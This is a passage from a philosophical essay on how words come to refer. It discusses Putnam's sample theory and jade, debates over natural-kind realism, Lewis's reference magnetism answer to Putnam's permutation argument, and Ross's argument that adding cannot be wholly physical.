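A more promising suggestion is that a word refers to the kind that explains the features the speaker was responding to. Suppose a tiger's stripes and shape prompted the speaker to use the word. Being a tiger explains the stripes, but being a mammal doesn't, since most mammals have none. If the speaker had been responding to the way the animal suckled its young, "mammal" would have been the better candidate. The relevant features are the ones that caused the speaker to use the word, so this suggestion doesn't obviously assume any content.

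It still doesn't give a single answer. An ecologist could say that the animal has stripes because it is a predator that hunts from cover, and a geneticist could cite a developmental process that also operates in other striped animals. Both explanations can be correct. We choose between them according to what we want to know, which brings us back to Putnam's point about interests.

### Jade

"Jade" is a real example of a word that turned out to cover two kinds. In the nineteenth century, chemists discovered that some of the stones people called jade were nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium, and others were jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. The two minerals look much alike, and carvers use them for similar things.

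The history of jade is something like a real Twin Earth case. Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite reached them in quantity from Burma in the eighteenth century. If "jade" worked the way Putnam says "water" did, jadeite was never jade, because it isn't the same mineral as the original samples, and everyone who called it jade was mistaken. But jewellers now sell both minerals as jade, and nobody accuses them of a mistake.

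Putnam's fallback conditions don't obviously help, because they apply when the samples don't share a nature, and the early samples did. Kripke could say that the reference changed, and Hacking uses jade to illustrate Kripke's remark that "real reference can shift to another real reference". That is possible, but we would then need to say when and why it changed.

Another possibility is that earlier use of the word had never settled whether "the same kind" meant the same mineral or the same sort of carving stone. Nephrite is both a mineral and a tough, attractive stone for carving, and nobody had needed to decide between the two until jadeite arrived. If that is right, Londoners who received shiploads of XYZ in 1750 might have drunk it for a century and then concluded, when chemists analysed it, that there were two kinds of water.

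Water and XYZ look similar but have different structures, and the same is true of the two minerals called "jade". So if "water" excludes XYZ while "jade" includes jadeite, the reason must lie mostly with the speakers. Hacking reports that Joseph LaPorte, a philosopher who studied jade closely, doesn't think the qua problem is fatal to Putnam's theory. LaPorte may be right, provided we accept that a sample's hidden nature fixes a word's reference only when speakers treat that nature as decisive.

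### Whether nature supplies one set of kinds

The qua problem would be easier if each sample belonged to only a few kinds, as philosophers of language have often hoped. Crane observes that they work out what kinds must be like for their theory of reference to succeed, while philosophers of science ask which groupings support prediction and explanation. The groupings that do so may not suit the theory of reference.

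Essentialism would suit this account best. It holds that each natural kind has an essence, a property or set of properties that all its members have and nothing else does. Every atom of gold, for example, has seventy-nine protons. Traditional realists also thought that kinds formed a single hierarchy, in which two kinds could overlap only if one included the other. This would rule out some of the candidates in the tiger example. "Cat" and "mammal" would remain, but "predator" would not, because it includes some but not all mammals, birds and fish.

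Even then, we would not know which level of the hierarchy a word refers to. Locke made fun of the idea that Alexander the Great's horse Bucephalus had one essence as a body, another as an animal and another as a horse. An essentialist can reply that the levels are real and that Bucephalus belonged to all of them. But if Bucephalus belonged to all of them, we can't tell from his essence which level somebody was talking about.

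Essentialism also has trouble with living things. In *Is Semantics Possible?* (1970), Putnam treated both lemons and gold as natural kinds and supposed that a lemon's essential nature was its chromosome structure. Hacking says that biologists no longer think chromosomes settle the matter so neatly. Some essentialists have concluded that species are not natural kinds, which leaves "tiger" without a kind to refer to. Koslicki suggests dropping the assumption that every natural kind must have an essence, and Hacking adds that the causal story about names works well without that assumption. Taxonomists name a new insect from a handful of specimens in a museum cabinet, and the name then covers any insect that is like these in the ways that matter to taxonomists.

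Richard Boyd designed his theory for such cases. A *homeostatic property cluster* is a group of properties that tend to occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Tigers usually have stripes, four legs and a taste for meat, and interbreeding and shared development help to maintain the pattern. A three-legged tiger is still a tiger, because a member of the kind need not have every property in the cluster. Ereshefsky and Reydon (2014), in *Scientific kinds*, object that the theory excludes many of the kinds that scientists use. A different problem arises for reference, because so many clusters count as kinds. Mechanisms keep together the properties of tigers, of cats and of mammals, and the theory doesn't specify how tight a cluster has to be for a word to refer to it.

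Magnus argues in *NK≠HPC* that Boyd's own view differs from the popular version. By 2010 Boyd held that a natural kind is little more than a kind term and its use in fitting our inferences to the world's causal structure. He insisted that our practices have to fit that structure, not the other way round, so most ways of classifying things will fail. This is a fair defence of realism. But if a kind partly consists in how we use the word for it, we can't explain what the word refers to by appealing to the kind as something independent of that use.

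John Dupré goes further. People who fish for a living might once have counted whales as fish, and they could have made many reliable predictions on that basis. Dupré thinks their category has as good a claim to be real as the zoologist's category of mammals. Chakravartty, in *Last Chance Saloons for Natural Kind Realism*, mentions that many indigenous classifications similarly group bats with birds, since both typically fly, have light bones and spread seeds. Dupré's realism still excludes groupings as useless as the contents of a dustbin. But it doesn't settle whether a sailor who pointed at a whale and said "fish" was naming a kind that included whales or making a mistake about them.

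Perhaps we could tell from the sailor's purposes which kind the word refers to. Magnus (2018), in *How to be a Realist about Natural Kinds*, argues that a category is a natural kind only *for a domain*, meaning a range of things and phenomena that people might investigate. For example, "top quark" is a natural kind for particle physics but not for ecology.

Magnus uses this to answer Laura Franklin-Hall, who argues that kinds can't be fully independent of us if different interests would have led scientists to different ones. He replies that scientists with other interests would have investigated other domains and discovered other facts, which would be just as objective. He compares this to two people exploring different rooms of his house, which doesn't make the rooms subjective.

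This reply defends realism well, and it makes the problem about reference easier to state. A sample can fix a kind only within a domain, so something about the speaker has to supply the domain. Even a domain is not always enough. Magnus says that species, predators and groups of animals with similar immune systems are all natural kinds in biology, and that elements and isotopes are both natural kinds in chemistry. Someone who pointed at a tiger while definitely doing biology would still have several kinds to choose from.

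### Can realism about kinds survive?

Chakravartty thinks most defenders of these positions have given up realism about kinds without admitting it. He argues that our interests could *filter* kinds, by leading us to notice some of the many that exist anyway, or *constitute* them, so that a group is a kind because we treat it as one. Only filtering is compatible with realism, and he thinks several recent authors shift between the two.

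Suppose a realist sticks to filtering and accepts that there are many overlapping kinds. Chakravartty asks which categories should count as kinds. If the realist counts only some of the categories that support successful predictions, they need a reason to favour those. Realists have suggested that the favoured kinds are more important or more scientific, or that they serve better purposes, but Chakravartty argues that all these standards reflect what human beings care about, which would make the choice of kinds a convention. If the realist instead counts every category that supports successful predictions, they must include money, and they can't say that money exists independently of what we think, because it exists only because people believe it to be money.

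The argument about money seems the weaker half. A realist can use a distinction of Franklin-Hall's, quoted by Magnus, between whether things exist and whether they form a kind. Only whether they form a kind has to be independent of us. Banknotes are money because people believe they are, but economists can make good predictions about money even if nobody believes it is a *kind*.

The other half is harder to answer. A realist can say that there is a fact about what makes some kinds more natural than others, even though we may be unable to state it. Followers of Putnam can readily say this, because they already think that the chemistry of water fixed the meaning of "water" when nobody knew any chemistry. If some kinds are more natural than others, this difference might likewise affect what our words mean without our knowing. But they would have to show that the difference exists and that it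 affects meaning.

Chakravartty himself thinks that similarities, clusters of properties and causal mechanisms can all exist independently of us, and that they make many of our claims about kinds objectively true. A version of the sample theory could survive on this view. "Water" would apply to whatever was similar to the samples in certain respects. The similarities would be real, but the speaker would have to determine which respects count, because any two things are similar in some ways and different in others.

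### Weeds, chairs and bachelors

Many words don't name natural kinds. Suppose somebody tries to introduce the word "weed" by pointing at a dandelion. On the sample theory, the dandelion's hidden nature would make the word refer to dandelions, or perhaps to plants. But a weed is a plant growing where people don't want it, so a dandelion grown for salad is not a weed. The theory gives the wrong result because being a weed depends on what people want rather than on the plant's hidden nature.

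Koslicki says that "chair" might turn out to be a more natural category than "weed", even though people make chairs and weeds grow by themselves. We can at least make some useful generalisations about chairs. But chairs have no common hidden structure for scientists to discover, so no expert could tell us that many of the things we call chairs are really something else. Putnam uses "chair" as an example of a word that involves no division of linguistic labour.

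The line between these words and words like "water" isn't sharp. Putnam took seriously the possibility that glass bottles might turn out to be organisms. If they did, we might well still call them bottles, which would suggest that "bottle" doesn't simply mean a container someone made. Still, a shared inner nature isn't what makes us count a glass bottle and a plastic one as the same kind of thing.

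"Bachelor" is different again, because we can define it. Putnam's definition is "man who has never been married". Aristotelians had a similar category of compound terms. Ayers lists "musician", for a man who is musical, and "palfrey", for a horse that ambles, and says that no natural kind corresponds to either. When a man gives up music, he is no longer a musician, but nothing has gone out of existence. Aristotle made up a word for a fair-skinned man, presumably to show how easily we can invent such terms.

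The meaning of "bachelor" seems at least as definite as the meaning of "tiger". If "bachelor" gets its meaning from the simpler words in its definition, "a man who has never married", it might depend on natural kinds indirectly, because "man" might refer to one. But marriage depends on laws and customs, and "never" doesn't name a kind of thing. So either the meaning of "bachelor" is much less definite than it seems, or something other than natural kinds can make a meaning definite.

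## Choosing the interpretation that assigns the most natural properties

Samples fix the reference of words one at a time, if they fix it at all. In the late 1970s, Putnam put forward an argument about every word in a language at once. He argued that knowing exactly which sentences of English are true would still leave open whether "cat" refers to cats or to cherries. In the best-known realist reply, David Lewis argued that some properties are more natural than others, because they mark real similarities in the world, and that our words refer to the more natural candidates when other things are equal. Philosophers call this view *reference magnetism*. Unlike the sample theory, it applies to "bachelor" as well as "tiger", and it doesn't need a sharp line between kinds and other groupings.

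### Cats, mats and cherries

To *interpret* a language, in the logician's sense, we assign an object to each name and an extension to each predicate, such as "cat". For a predicate such as "is on", the extension is a set of ordered pairs. Putnam's *permutation argument* starts from the interpretation that we would all consider correct and shuffles it. We choose a permutation π, which sends each object in the world to an object, never sends two objects to the same one and leaves none out. Then we change the interpretation as follows:

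- If a name referred to x, it now refers to π(x).
- If a predicate was true of x, it is now true of π(x).
- If a predicate such as "is on" held between x and y, in that order, it now holds between π(x) and π(y).

A sentence of the form "a is F" is true if the extension of F contains the object that "a" names. The permutation changes the object named and the members of the extension in the same way, so the sentence is still true if it was true before. "Something is F" is true if the extension has at least one member, and a permutation doesn't change the number of members. The same goes for longer sentences that combine these with words like "and" and "not".

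Suppose the world contains only a cat called Nana, a mat and a cherry, and Nana is on the mat. Let π send Nana to the cherry, the cherry to the mat, and the mat to Nana.

| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Nana" | Nana | the cherry |
| "cat" | Nana | the cherry |
| "mat" | the mat | Nana |
| "cherry" | the cherry | the mat |
| "is on" | (Nana, the mat) | (the cherry, Nana) |

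"A cat is on a mat" is true on both the ordinary interpretation and the permuted one, where "cat" applies to the cherry, "mat" applies to Nana, and "is on" holds between them. "A cherry is on a mat" is false on both. Every other sentence in this small language also has the same truth value on both interpretations.

We can extend the trick to situations that haven't arisen by making "cat" true of the cherry in exactly those situations where Nana is a cat. The two interpretations then agree about when each sentence would be true, so a speaker's reactions to new situations won't show which one is correct either. Sud, in *Reference Magnetism Beyond the Predicate*, points out that "dog" could even apply to a number while every sentence kept its truth conditions. The argument is usually attributed to Putnam, but Sud notes that John Wallace had already worked out a version in the mid-1970s. A permuted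 interpretation gives every sentence the same truth conditions as the ordinary one, unlike Kripke's quaddition, which differs from addition on sums that nobody has done.

Putnam argued against the realist belief that even an ideal theory, one that fits all possible evidence, might be false. Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, reconstructs the argument with a detective who says that Jack the Ripper did certain things. The name refers to whoever did those things, or came closest to doing them. This works because the detective's other words already refer to something. What Lewis calls *global descriptivism* explains all our words this way at once, so that they refer to whatever would make our whole theory of the world true. The problem is that nearly any world can make nearly any consistent theory true.

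Suppose someone's entire theory of the three-object world is "A cherry is on a mat, and no cat is on anything". The theory is wrong, but it becomes true if we let "cherry" apply to Nana and "cat" apply to the cherry, and keep the other words' meanings the same. Lewis compares this to a philosopher answering every counterexample by saying his critics have misread him, because he intended his theory to have no counterexamples.

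### "Just more theory"

One objection is that cats, not cherries, cause people to say "cat", so we could rule out the permuted interpretation by requiring that words refer to what causes us to use them. Putnam replied that this requirement is *just more theory*. To state it, we have to add a sentence to our theory of the world, such as "'Cat' refers to the things that cause people to say 'cat'". But we can reinterpret "refers" and "cause" along with the theory's other words.

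*Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference* (Williams 2010) describes how Hartry Field did this for causation. Field defined a substitute, causation*, which relates one event to another if the first is the permuted image of an event that really causes the second. If we interpret "cause" as causation*, the sentence about "cat" is true even though "cat" applies to cherries.

Lewis thinks that Putnam has misunderstood the requirement, which is that "cat" must refer to things that really do cause us to use the word. Putnam takes it to mean that a correct interpretation must make some sentence about causes come out true.

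Putnam could then ask what the word "cause" refers to in this explanation, and he could ask the same about the words in any answer the realist gives. Lewis accepts that the realist can never win a debate with these rules. But the realist's account of what makes words refer may still be true, including of the words used to state it.

Lewis thinks Putnam's reply is tempting for a deeper reason. Language is a human convention, so it seems that any constraint on reference must hold because we adopted it. Lewis quotes Putnam as writing, "We interpret our languages or nothing does." But if we had to adopt every constraint, each one would be one more thing we say or think, and would itself need interpreting. Lewis concludes that at least one constraint must be a fact about the world that holds whether or not anyone has stated it, so reference isn't entirely our own doing.

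This shows that a constraint could fix reference, but not that one does. Lewis infers that one does from the absurdity of Putnam's conclusion. *Lewis's Global Descriptivism and Reference Magnetism* (Janssen-Lauret and MacBride, 2019) quotes letters in which he acknowledges the limits of this inference. In 1989 the philosopher Barry Taylor convinced him that nothing he could say would force Putnam to concede. Lewis later told a friend that he would happily settle for a draw, because he could then go on believing that "cat" does not refer to cherries.

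### Weighing fit against naturalness

The constraint described so far could be causal, but Lewis thought that causal theories of reference work often rather than always, and he preferred to treat causes as part of the descriptions we associate with words. He therefore took a different constraint from G. H. Merrill, who was not a realist himself but had suggested how realists should answer Putnam. Merrill proposed that only sets whose boundaries follow real similarities and differences are fit to be the extension of a word.

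The restriction is needed because Lewis held, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Natural/Non-Natural Distinction*, that every set of actual and possible objects has a matching property, the property of belonging to that set. Nearly all of these sets are useless jumbles. Merrill treated eligibility as all or nothing, but Lewis made it a matter of degree. Silver things form a more natural class than metal things, metal things a more natural class than green things, and green things a more natural class than grue things. Even grue things form a much more natural class than a set chosen at random.

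Lewis called the most natural properties *perfectly natural* and expected physics to discover them. His examples are mass and electric charge. Other properties are more natural the more briefly they can be defined in terms of the perfectly natural ones.

The correct interpretation then strikes the best balance between fitting what speakers say and assigning natural properties to their words. As a simplified formula:

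score = fit − k × complexity

Here, *fit* is how many of the sentences speakers accept come out true. *Complexity* is the total length of the shortest definitions, in terms of perfectly natural properties, of everything we assign to the words. The positive number k sets how much complexity counts. Lewis gave no such numbers and said the terms of the trade-off are vague. For a definition's length, we can use the toy measure in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* (Williams 2011), which counts connectives such as "and", "or" and "not".

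Suppose that being a cat, being a mat, being a cherry and being on something are all perfectly natural. The ordinary interpretation of the three-object language then has a complexity of 0. The permuted interpretation makes exactly the same sentences true, so it has the same fit. Its assignments to "cat", "mat" and "cherry" are also just as natural. For example, "cat" now means cherry, and being a cherry is perfectly natural, so looking at "cat" alone wouldn't show which interpretation is better. But "is on" now has to hold only between the cherry and Nana, and the shortest definition of that relation is "x is a cherry and y is a cat". This definition contains one connective, so the permuted interpretation has a complexity of 1 and the ordinary interpretation has the higher score.

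A second example shows fit outweighing naturalness. Suppose somebody has called ten emeralds "green", all of them green and all examined before time t. The word could mean green or grue, and both make all ten sentences true. If green, blue and being examined before t count as perfectly natural, then green has a complexity of 0. Grue has a complexity of 4, because its definition, "examined before t and green, or not examined before t and blue", contains "and" twice, "or" once and "not" once. With k = 1, green scores 10 and grue scores 6. But suppose that after t the speaker also calls six newly examined blue things "green". Green still scores 10, while grue now scores 16 − 4 = 12. This is how a word can have an unnatural meaning when people use it in a sufficiently unnatural way. (Lewis's followers say that "plus" means addition rather than quaddition for the same sort of reason.)

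The rule also gives a better account of mistakes than the contrast cases in the sample theory did. Those failed because we had to know what a word meant before we could tell which refusals to apply it were errors. With this rule, we count every use, find the interpretation with the best score, and treat any use it makes false as a mistake. Someone who once called a fox a dog in the fog has probably said of several foxes in daylight that they weren't dogs. If "dog" meant canid, the remark in the fog would be true, but the daylight remarks would all be false.

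But naturalness contributes almost nothing to this result, since canids seem about as natural a group as dogs. If the speaker had never seen a fox in daylight, or any other wild canid, "canid" would fit everything they had said, including the remark in the fog, and would score higher than "dog". Naturalness doesn't help much with Quine's rabbits either, since Lewis admits in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts and rabbit stages seem only a little less eligible than rabbits, if they are less eligible at all.

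The history of science may provide some evidence for magnetism. Before the twentieth century, physicists used "mass" in ways that fitted two quantities equally well: rest mass, and the sum of rest mass and kinetic energy. Field concluded that their word didn't determinately refer to either one, and Lewis cites the case as an example of harmless indeterminacy. Williams suggests instead that when we say Newton had theories about mass, we take him to have meant rest mass. Magnetism predicts this, because rest mass doesn't depend on the observer's frame of reference and so is the more interesting quantity. But Williams notes that a causal theory could predict it too, if rest mass alone had the right kind of effects.

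### From quarks to cats

Pretending that being a cat is perfectly natural hides a serious difficulty. Lewis thought that the perfectly natural properties belong to fundamental physics, but people were talking about cats long before anyone had heard of quarks. His answer was that being a cat, a pencil or a puddle is moderately natural. Defining any of these properties in terms of particles would take a long definition, but defining the jumbled properties would take a far longer one.

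Williams says he has no idea what such a definition would look like for shoes, string or sealing wax. Without one, we can't be confident that the right interpretation has the best score, and we may even have reason to doubt it. Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, points out that we can always interpret a consistent theory as a set of true claims about numbers. He thinks it far from obvious that this requires especially unnatural properties of numbers. If it takes millions of symbols to define a cat in terms of particles, an interpretation on which "cat" applies to certain numbers might well be simpler.

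Lewis's defenders can say that the length of definitions doesn't matter when we compare one animal with another, since both need about equally long definitions in physical terms. This may be enough to favor interpreting a representation as being about cats rather than a jumble of cats and cherries, but it doesn't help with numbers.

A more drastic remedy is to say that biology and geology discover perfectly natural properties too, so the definition of a cat can start from properties much closer to cats. Williams objects that this doesn't help much with shoes, which no science studies. It also becomes hard to say which sciences to exclude. If every science has its own perfectly natural properties, then psychology and the study of meaning might have theirs, and reference itself might be one of them. Reference would then need no explanation, but Lewis set out to explain it.

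Lewis could rank interpretations by adding up the lengths of definitions. If we instead accept as a basic fact that some properties are more natural than others, and naturalness is only an ordering, we have no lengths to add, and a ranking of properties doesn't automatically give us a ranking of interpretations. Williams imagines a language with three predicates, "rock", "tree" and "human", and three interpretations, A, B and C. For "rock", A assigns the most natural property, then B, then C. For "tree", the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. A does better than B on two of the three words, B does better than C on two, and C does better than A on two, so none of them is best overall.

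Williams also considers measuring the length of definitions in ordinary English, where "shoe" is as short as a definition can be. This would be circular, because it would explain reference by using what English words refer to. It would also give odd results for other languages. If the French used "vert" for a range of colours slightly bluer than green, the scoring rule would still favour interpreting "vert" as green.

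### Whether the ranking is a convention

Lewis could answer Putnam because Putnam was reinterpreting the words Lewis had used to state the constraint. Williams, developing Field's work, raises a different problem by imagining two theorists, Sensible Sandy and Crazy Cate. Sandy agrees with Lewis, but Cate ranks properties by how *natural\** they are, where the perfectly natural\* properties are the permuted images of the perfectly natural ones. The permuted interpretation scores better by her standard, so she thinks "cat" refers to what we would call the permuted images of cats. Cate is proposing a rival constraint rather than reinterpreting Sandy's words, and her constraint is as much a fact about the world as Sandy's.

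Sandy's and Cate's accounts of reference agree about when every sentence is true. Following Field, Williams argues that if psychology and other subjects need only these truth conditions from a theory of meaning, the choice between the two accounts may be a convention, like driving on the left or the right.

Some conventions are better than others, though. Williams imagines a country where drivers change sides at midday, so one stopped watch could cause chaos. Cate's theory seems similarly perverse because it is needlessly complicated. Cate would disagree, since she measures complexity from natural\* properties, and Sandy's theory looks complicated by that measure. To break the deadlock, Williams borrows Theodore Sider's idea that we should aim to think in terms that match the structure of the world, as well as to believe what is true.

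If Sider is right, there is an objective reason to prefer Sandy's account. But this reason concerns how we ought to think, and it isn't a natural kind or a property of cats. Without such a reason, even if nature had exactly the divisions Lewis believed in, our words would refer to cats only because we had chosen to study one relation between words and things rather than another.

### Secret meanings

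Tim Button and Jared Warren have asked how we could find out which properties are natural. Lewis might reply that we don't have to. In Putnam's story, "water" excluded XYZ before anyone knew any chemistry, and naturalness could likewise affect what a word means without our knowledge. But if we had no idea which properties were natural, we wouldn't know what our own words meant.

A better reply is that we already rely on some knowledge of which properties are natural whenever we learn from experience. We expect the next emerald to be green rather than grue, and we revise our expectations about which properties are worth generalising about. If the properties that support good predictions are the same ones that attract reference, then magnetism raises no new question about how we know them. The difficulty with this assumption is that we can prefer some predictions to others without believing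 that the preference has anything to do with what words mean.

Schwarz gives an example of how strange the consequences could be. Suppose he introduces the word "poiu" to mean either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. The members of the administration form a much more natural class on their own, so the word might turn out to mean just them, without anyone, including Schwarz, knowing. He thinks a word can't have such a secret meaning if people intend to use it in one way and expect others to do the same.

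We could avoid this result by giving explicit definitions much more weight than other uses of a word. But then we can't measure fit just by counting sentences, and we have to look at what people intend. Schwarz thinks that intentions also explain the cases that seem to favour magnetism. If whales were never fish, even when everybody called them fish, this may be because speakers intended "fish" to apply only to animals that were biologically similar. Speakers have no such intention for "bachelor", so nobody expects to discover that some unmarried men lack a hidden feature required for being a bachelor. Intentions explain this difference between the words better than a constraint that applies to every word. However, this explanation takes the content of the intentions for granted, and that content needs explaining too.

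### Words such as "something"

Lewis's ranking covers properties, which are what predicates stand for. Sud argues that this isn't enough, even if magnetism is otherwise correct, because we can also reinterpret logical words.

Sud treats the meaning of "something" as a function that takes the meaning of a predicate, such as "is a cat", and returns the meaning of a sentence, "Something is a cat". Now suppose there is a predicate meaning that no expression in our language can convey. This is plausible, since a language without any words for knowledge couldn't express everything that ours can, and a richer language might express things that ours can't. Sud defines a twisted version of "something" that returns the usual result for every predicate meaning except this one, for which it returns the claim that monkeys fly. Because we can't express that meaning, the twist doesn't change the truth conditions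 of any of our sentences. The predicates also keep their ordinary, natural meanings, so the twisted interpretation ties with the ordinary one on both fit and naturalness.

Sud constructs another case to address the objection that the meaning of a logical word might be just its role in reasoning, which stays the same. In this case, a predicate changes its meaning as well. He takes a predicate that couldn't apply to anything, such as "not identical to itself", and reinterprets it as standing for a perfectly natural property that nothing in the actual world has. Then he adjusts the meanings of the logical words so that every sentence keeps its truth conditions. The predicate's new meaning is wrong, even though it is at least as natural as the old one.

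Sud's remedy, which Sider had already defended on other grounds, is that the meanings of logical words can also be more or less natural. The ordinary meaning of "something" would then be more natural than the twisted one. Anyone who relies on magnetism to answer Putnam has a good reason to accept this. But what makes the ordinary meaning more natural isn't a kind of thing in the world, like gold or tigers. Lewis's constraint would therefore work only if the world had structure well beyond its kinds.

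### What Lewis believed

Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis held the view he is famous for in this debate. Schwarz argues that Lewis offered it only as the best reply on Putnam's terms. In most of his work, Lewis explained the meaning of sentences by conventions, which depend on what people believe and expect of one another. He also warned, near the beginning of his reply to Putnam, that it would be better to explain the content of thoughts first and then language.

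Janssen-Lauret and MacBride think Lewis's letters settle the question. In 1988, he described his position as "inegalitarian-descriptivist", meaning that words refer to whatever best fits our theory once we have excluded the very unnatural candidates. In 2001, the year he died, he wrote that fairly determinate thought or language requires reference magnetism, except in trivial cases. Schwarz answers in *Lewis on magnetism* that the letters are compatible with his reading, because Lewis believed that naturalness helps to fix what we think, and so indirectly what we say. Schwarz concedes that the strongest evidence against him is a footnote in another paper, where Lewis says that the more eligible candidate "wins by default".

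Both sides agree that Lewis used naturalness to explain the content of thoughts, which is the more basic problem. In Schwarz's example, a woman called Mary orders mushroom soup. We would say that she wants soup and believes that ordering it will get her some. But she would behave the same way if she wanted soup that turned into a kangaroo whenever nobody was looking, and believed she would get that. Lewis ruled out such interpretations partly because their contents are so unnatural. Schwarz doubts that we need naturalness for this, since it may be enough that people generally don't want such soup. A saucer of mud is about as natural as a bowl of soup, so we need a principle about what people tend to want to rule out the interpretation that Mary wanted mud.

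### Degrees of naturalness and Aristotelian forms

Putnam called Lewis's talk of elite classes "medieval-sounding". Lewis replied that if the medievals recognised objective divisions in the world, so much the better for them. Like the Aristotelians, he believes that things fall into groups whether or not we have words for them. But an Aristotelian thinks that a dog has a form that makes it a dog, while Lewis needs to claim only that dogs are a more natural class than most others. He can therefore accept Putnam's point that there are several good ways of classifying a dog. He can also accept that people can think about the contents of a dustbin without finding a form for them, since on his view an unnatural class is harder to think about but not impossible.

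The Aristotelian can more easily count ordinary kinds as natural. If the form of a dog is as real as the structure of an atom, we can call dogs a natural group without first defining them in terms of particles.

Haldane and Lewis differ most over how a thought comes to be about a kind. Haldane held that the mind receives the form of a dog. Lewis held that nothing passes from the dog to the thinker except ordinary causes and effects. He also didn't see why grasping Nana with some sixth sense would settle what "Nana" refers to if seeing her and holding her in our hands does not.

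But the idea of receiving a form at least explains why a thing's nature would matter to what we think. It is less clear why a property's naturalness should make us more likely to be talking about it, especially when, as Williams remarks, the ancient Romans knew nothing of the physics that makes it natural. One reply is that a theory of reference only needs to give the right results. Williams finds a better reply in Lewis's view of simplicity. We normally prefer the simplest theory that fits the evidence, but any theory becomes simple if we may invent a single word that means "the world is as this theory describes". To prevent this, Lewis measured simplicity in terms of natural properties. Naturalness then matters to what people's words mean because we should judge a theory of meaning by the same standard of simplicity as any other theory.

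This makes the appeal to naturalness much less arbitrary. It also means that what somebody refers to depends on which theory of their language is best, rather than on any particular connection between them and, say, a dog. When two theories are about equally simple, the speaker's behavior has to decide between them. For example, a theory on which the speaker means dogs is probably about as simple as one on which the speaker means canids.

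## Whether kinds in nature can settle that someone is adding

Dogs and tigers could belong to natural kinds. It is harder to say whether addition could, since nobody can point to a sample of it and it has no bones or genes to study. James Ross thought that nothing in the physical world could make it true that somebody is adding, rather than doing something that merely looks like adding. Since people do add, he concluded that their thinking is not entirely physical. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes that natural kinds can fix what we mean, because Ross believed in real natures as firmly as any Aristotelian, and argued that even the structure of a stone wall is as real as its stones.

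### An argument from arithmetic

Ross (1992), in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought*, reasons as follows:

1. Some thinking has a determinate form, such as adding.
2. No physical process has a form that is determinate in this way.
3. Therefore, such thinking is not wholly a physical process.

Ross says "wholly", which allows thoughts to have a physical medium, as speech does. He rejects only the view that they are nothing more than physical processes.

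The forms Ross has in mind are *pure functions*, which are abstract rules such as adding, squaring, or modus ponens (inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q"). A pure function covers every possible case, whatever carries it out. Ross thinks that a person who adds 11 and 11 is doing something that, barring mistakes, would have given 44 if the numbers had been 22 and 22. He doesn't think it matters that some numbers are too long for anyone to read, just as he doesn't count his inability to do modus ponens in Portuguese as a limit on his logic.

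A function is also more than a list of right answers. Ross imagines a device that goes to an address, collects an answer in an envelope and hands over the envelope unopened. The device could produce all the same outputs as an adding machine without adding.

To support the second premise, Ross borrows Kripke's quaddition and changes where it diverges from addition. One of his rival functions gives the sum for 10⁴⁰ years and one more than the sum after that. No machine will last long enough to reveal the difference. Even infinitely many outputs might not rule out a rival, because two functions can give the same results for all even numbers and different results for odd ones. To rule out every rival, a machine would have to work through every possible sum, which is impossible because that includes the sums it could have done instead of the ones it did.

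Ross says the late divergence only illustrates the problem. He thinks the problem is already there when the machine computes 2 + 2, because nothing about its gears makes this addition rather than quaddition. Kripke's sceptic concludes that there is no fact about which function the machine computes, whereas Ross concludes that it computes neither addition nor quaddition, because a process counts as adding only if it excludes rival functions.

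### Benzene rings

Ross accepts that nature contains definite structures, such as benzene rings and carbon crystals. He also mentions the molecular differences that explain why cocaine and novocaine behave differently. So we might ask how some atoms can definitely be a benzene ring when no process can definitely be adding.

Ross answers that the description of a benzene ring includes what it is made of, so nobody could build one out of brass gears. But a gear machine, an electronic calculator and a clerk with a pencil all seem able to add, so adding can't be identical with any particular arrangement of matter. If we ignore the carbon and hydrogen and ask which abstract pattern a benzene molecule fits, Ross thinks it fits incompatible patterns equally well. He says the same about falling bodies, which satisfy the textbook formula but also rival formulas that differ from it only in circumstances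 that never arise.

On this view, nature settles whether something is benzene but not whether anything is adding. A scientist who perfectly understood the brass in an adding machine would know how its wheels turn, but "adding" would still be our description of that motion.

This fits badly with Ross's view that the nature of lead solder explains how it melts. If that view is right, the same nature should also explain how the solder *would* melt on occasions that never come, and so settle much more than what actually happens. A rival law that gives a different result on those occasions is then false of solder, even if nobody could ever show it. Ross can insist that a nature is not a pure function. But the second premise was supposed to follow from the fact that rivals can differ beyond the actual cases, and for solder that fact does not leave open which law is true.

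### Mitosis and schmitosis

Peter Dillard, who first criticised Ross in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011), later made a similar point about cells. In mitosis, a cell's chromosomes are copied exactly into two new nuclei. Dillard imagines a rival process, *schmitosis*, which is the same for some enormous number of divisions, after which the new nuclei get an entirely different set of chromosomes. Every division so far fits both descriptions, yet nobody concludes that cells never really undergo mitosis, or that they need something immaterial to do it. Dillard suggests that mitosis is a physical process even though we can't infer it from lower-level physical facts, and that adding might be a physical process too.

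Feser accepts most of this. As an Aristotelian, he already believes that dogs, trees and even water are material things, even though their powers can't be reduced to those of their parts. But he thinks mitosis is the wrong comparison because it has no *semantic content*. A person who adds is thinking about numbers, whereas a dividing cell isn't thinking about anything.

This is a real difference, but it changes the argument. Ross could classify mitosis with benzene, as a process whose description mentions chromosomes. But mitosis still shows that a process can be of a definite kind even when some rival fits every case so far. Feser therefore can't support the second premise just by describing a rival such as quaddition. He needs to show that physical processes face a special difficulty in having *meaning*.

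Mitosis can also go right or wrong, as adding seems to require. When a dividing cell sends both copies of a chromosome to the same side, biologists call this an error in mitosis rather than a different process done correctly. So a natural kind of process may come with a standard of correctness, although this doesn't make anything in the cell stand for a number.

### What the machine would have done

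If we ignore quantum effects, the complete physical facts about an adding machine determine what it would display for any keys we might press, including combinations that nobody will ever try. Robert Oerter, a physicist who debated the argument with Feser, objected to Ross along these lines. If the facts we have leave the next output open, we can ask for more, such as whether a wire is about to burn out. Oerter concluded that Ross had shown only that we are ignorant about the machine, not that there is no fact about which function it computes.

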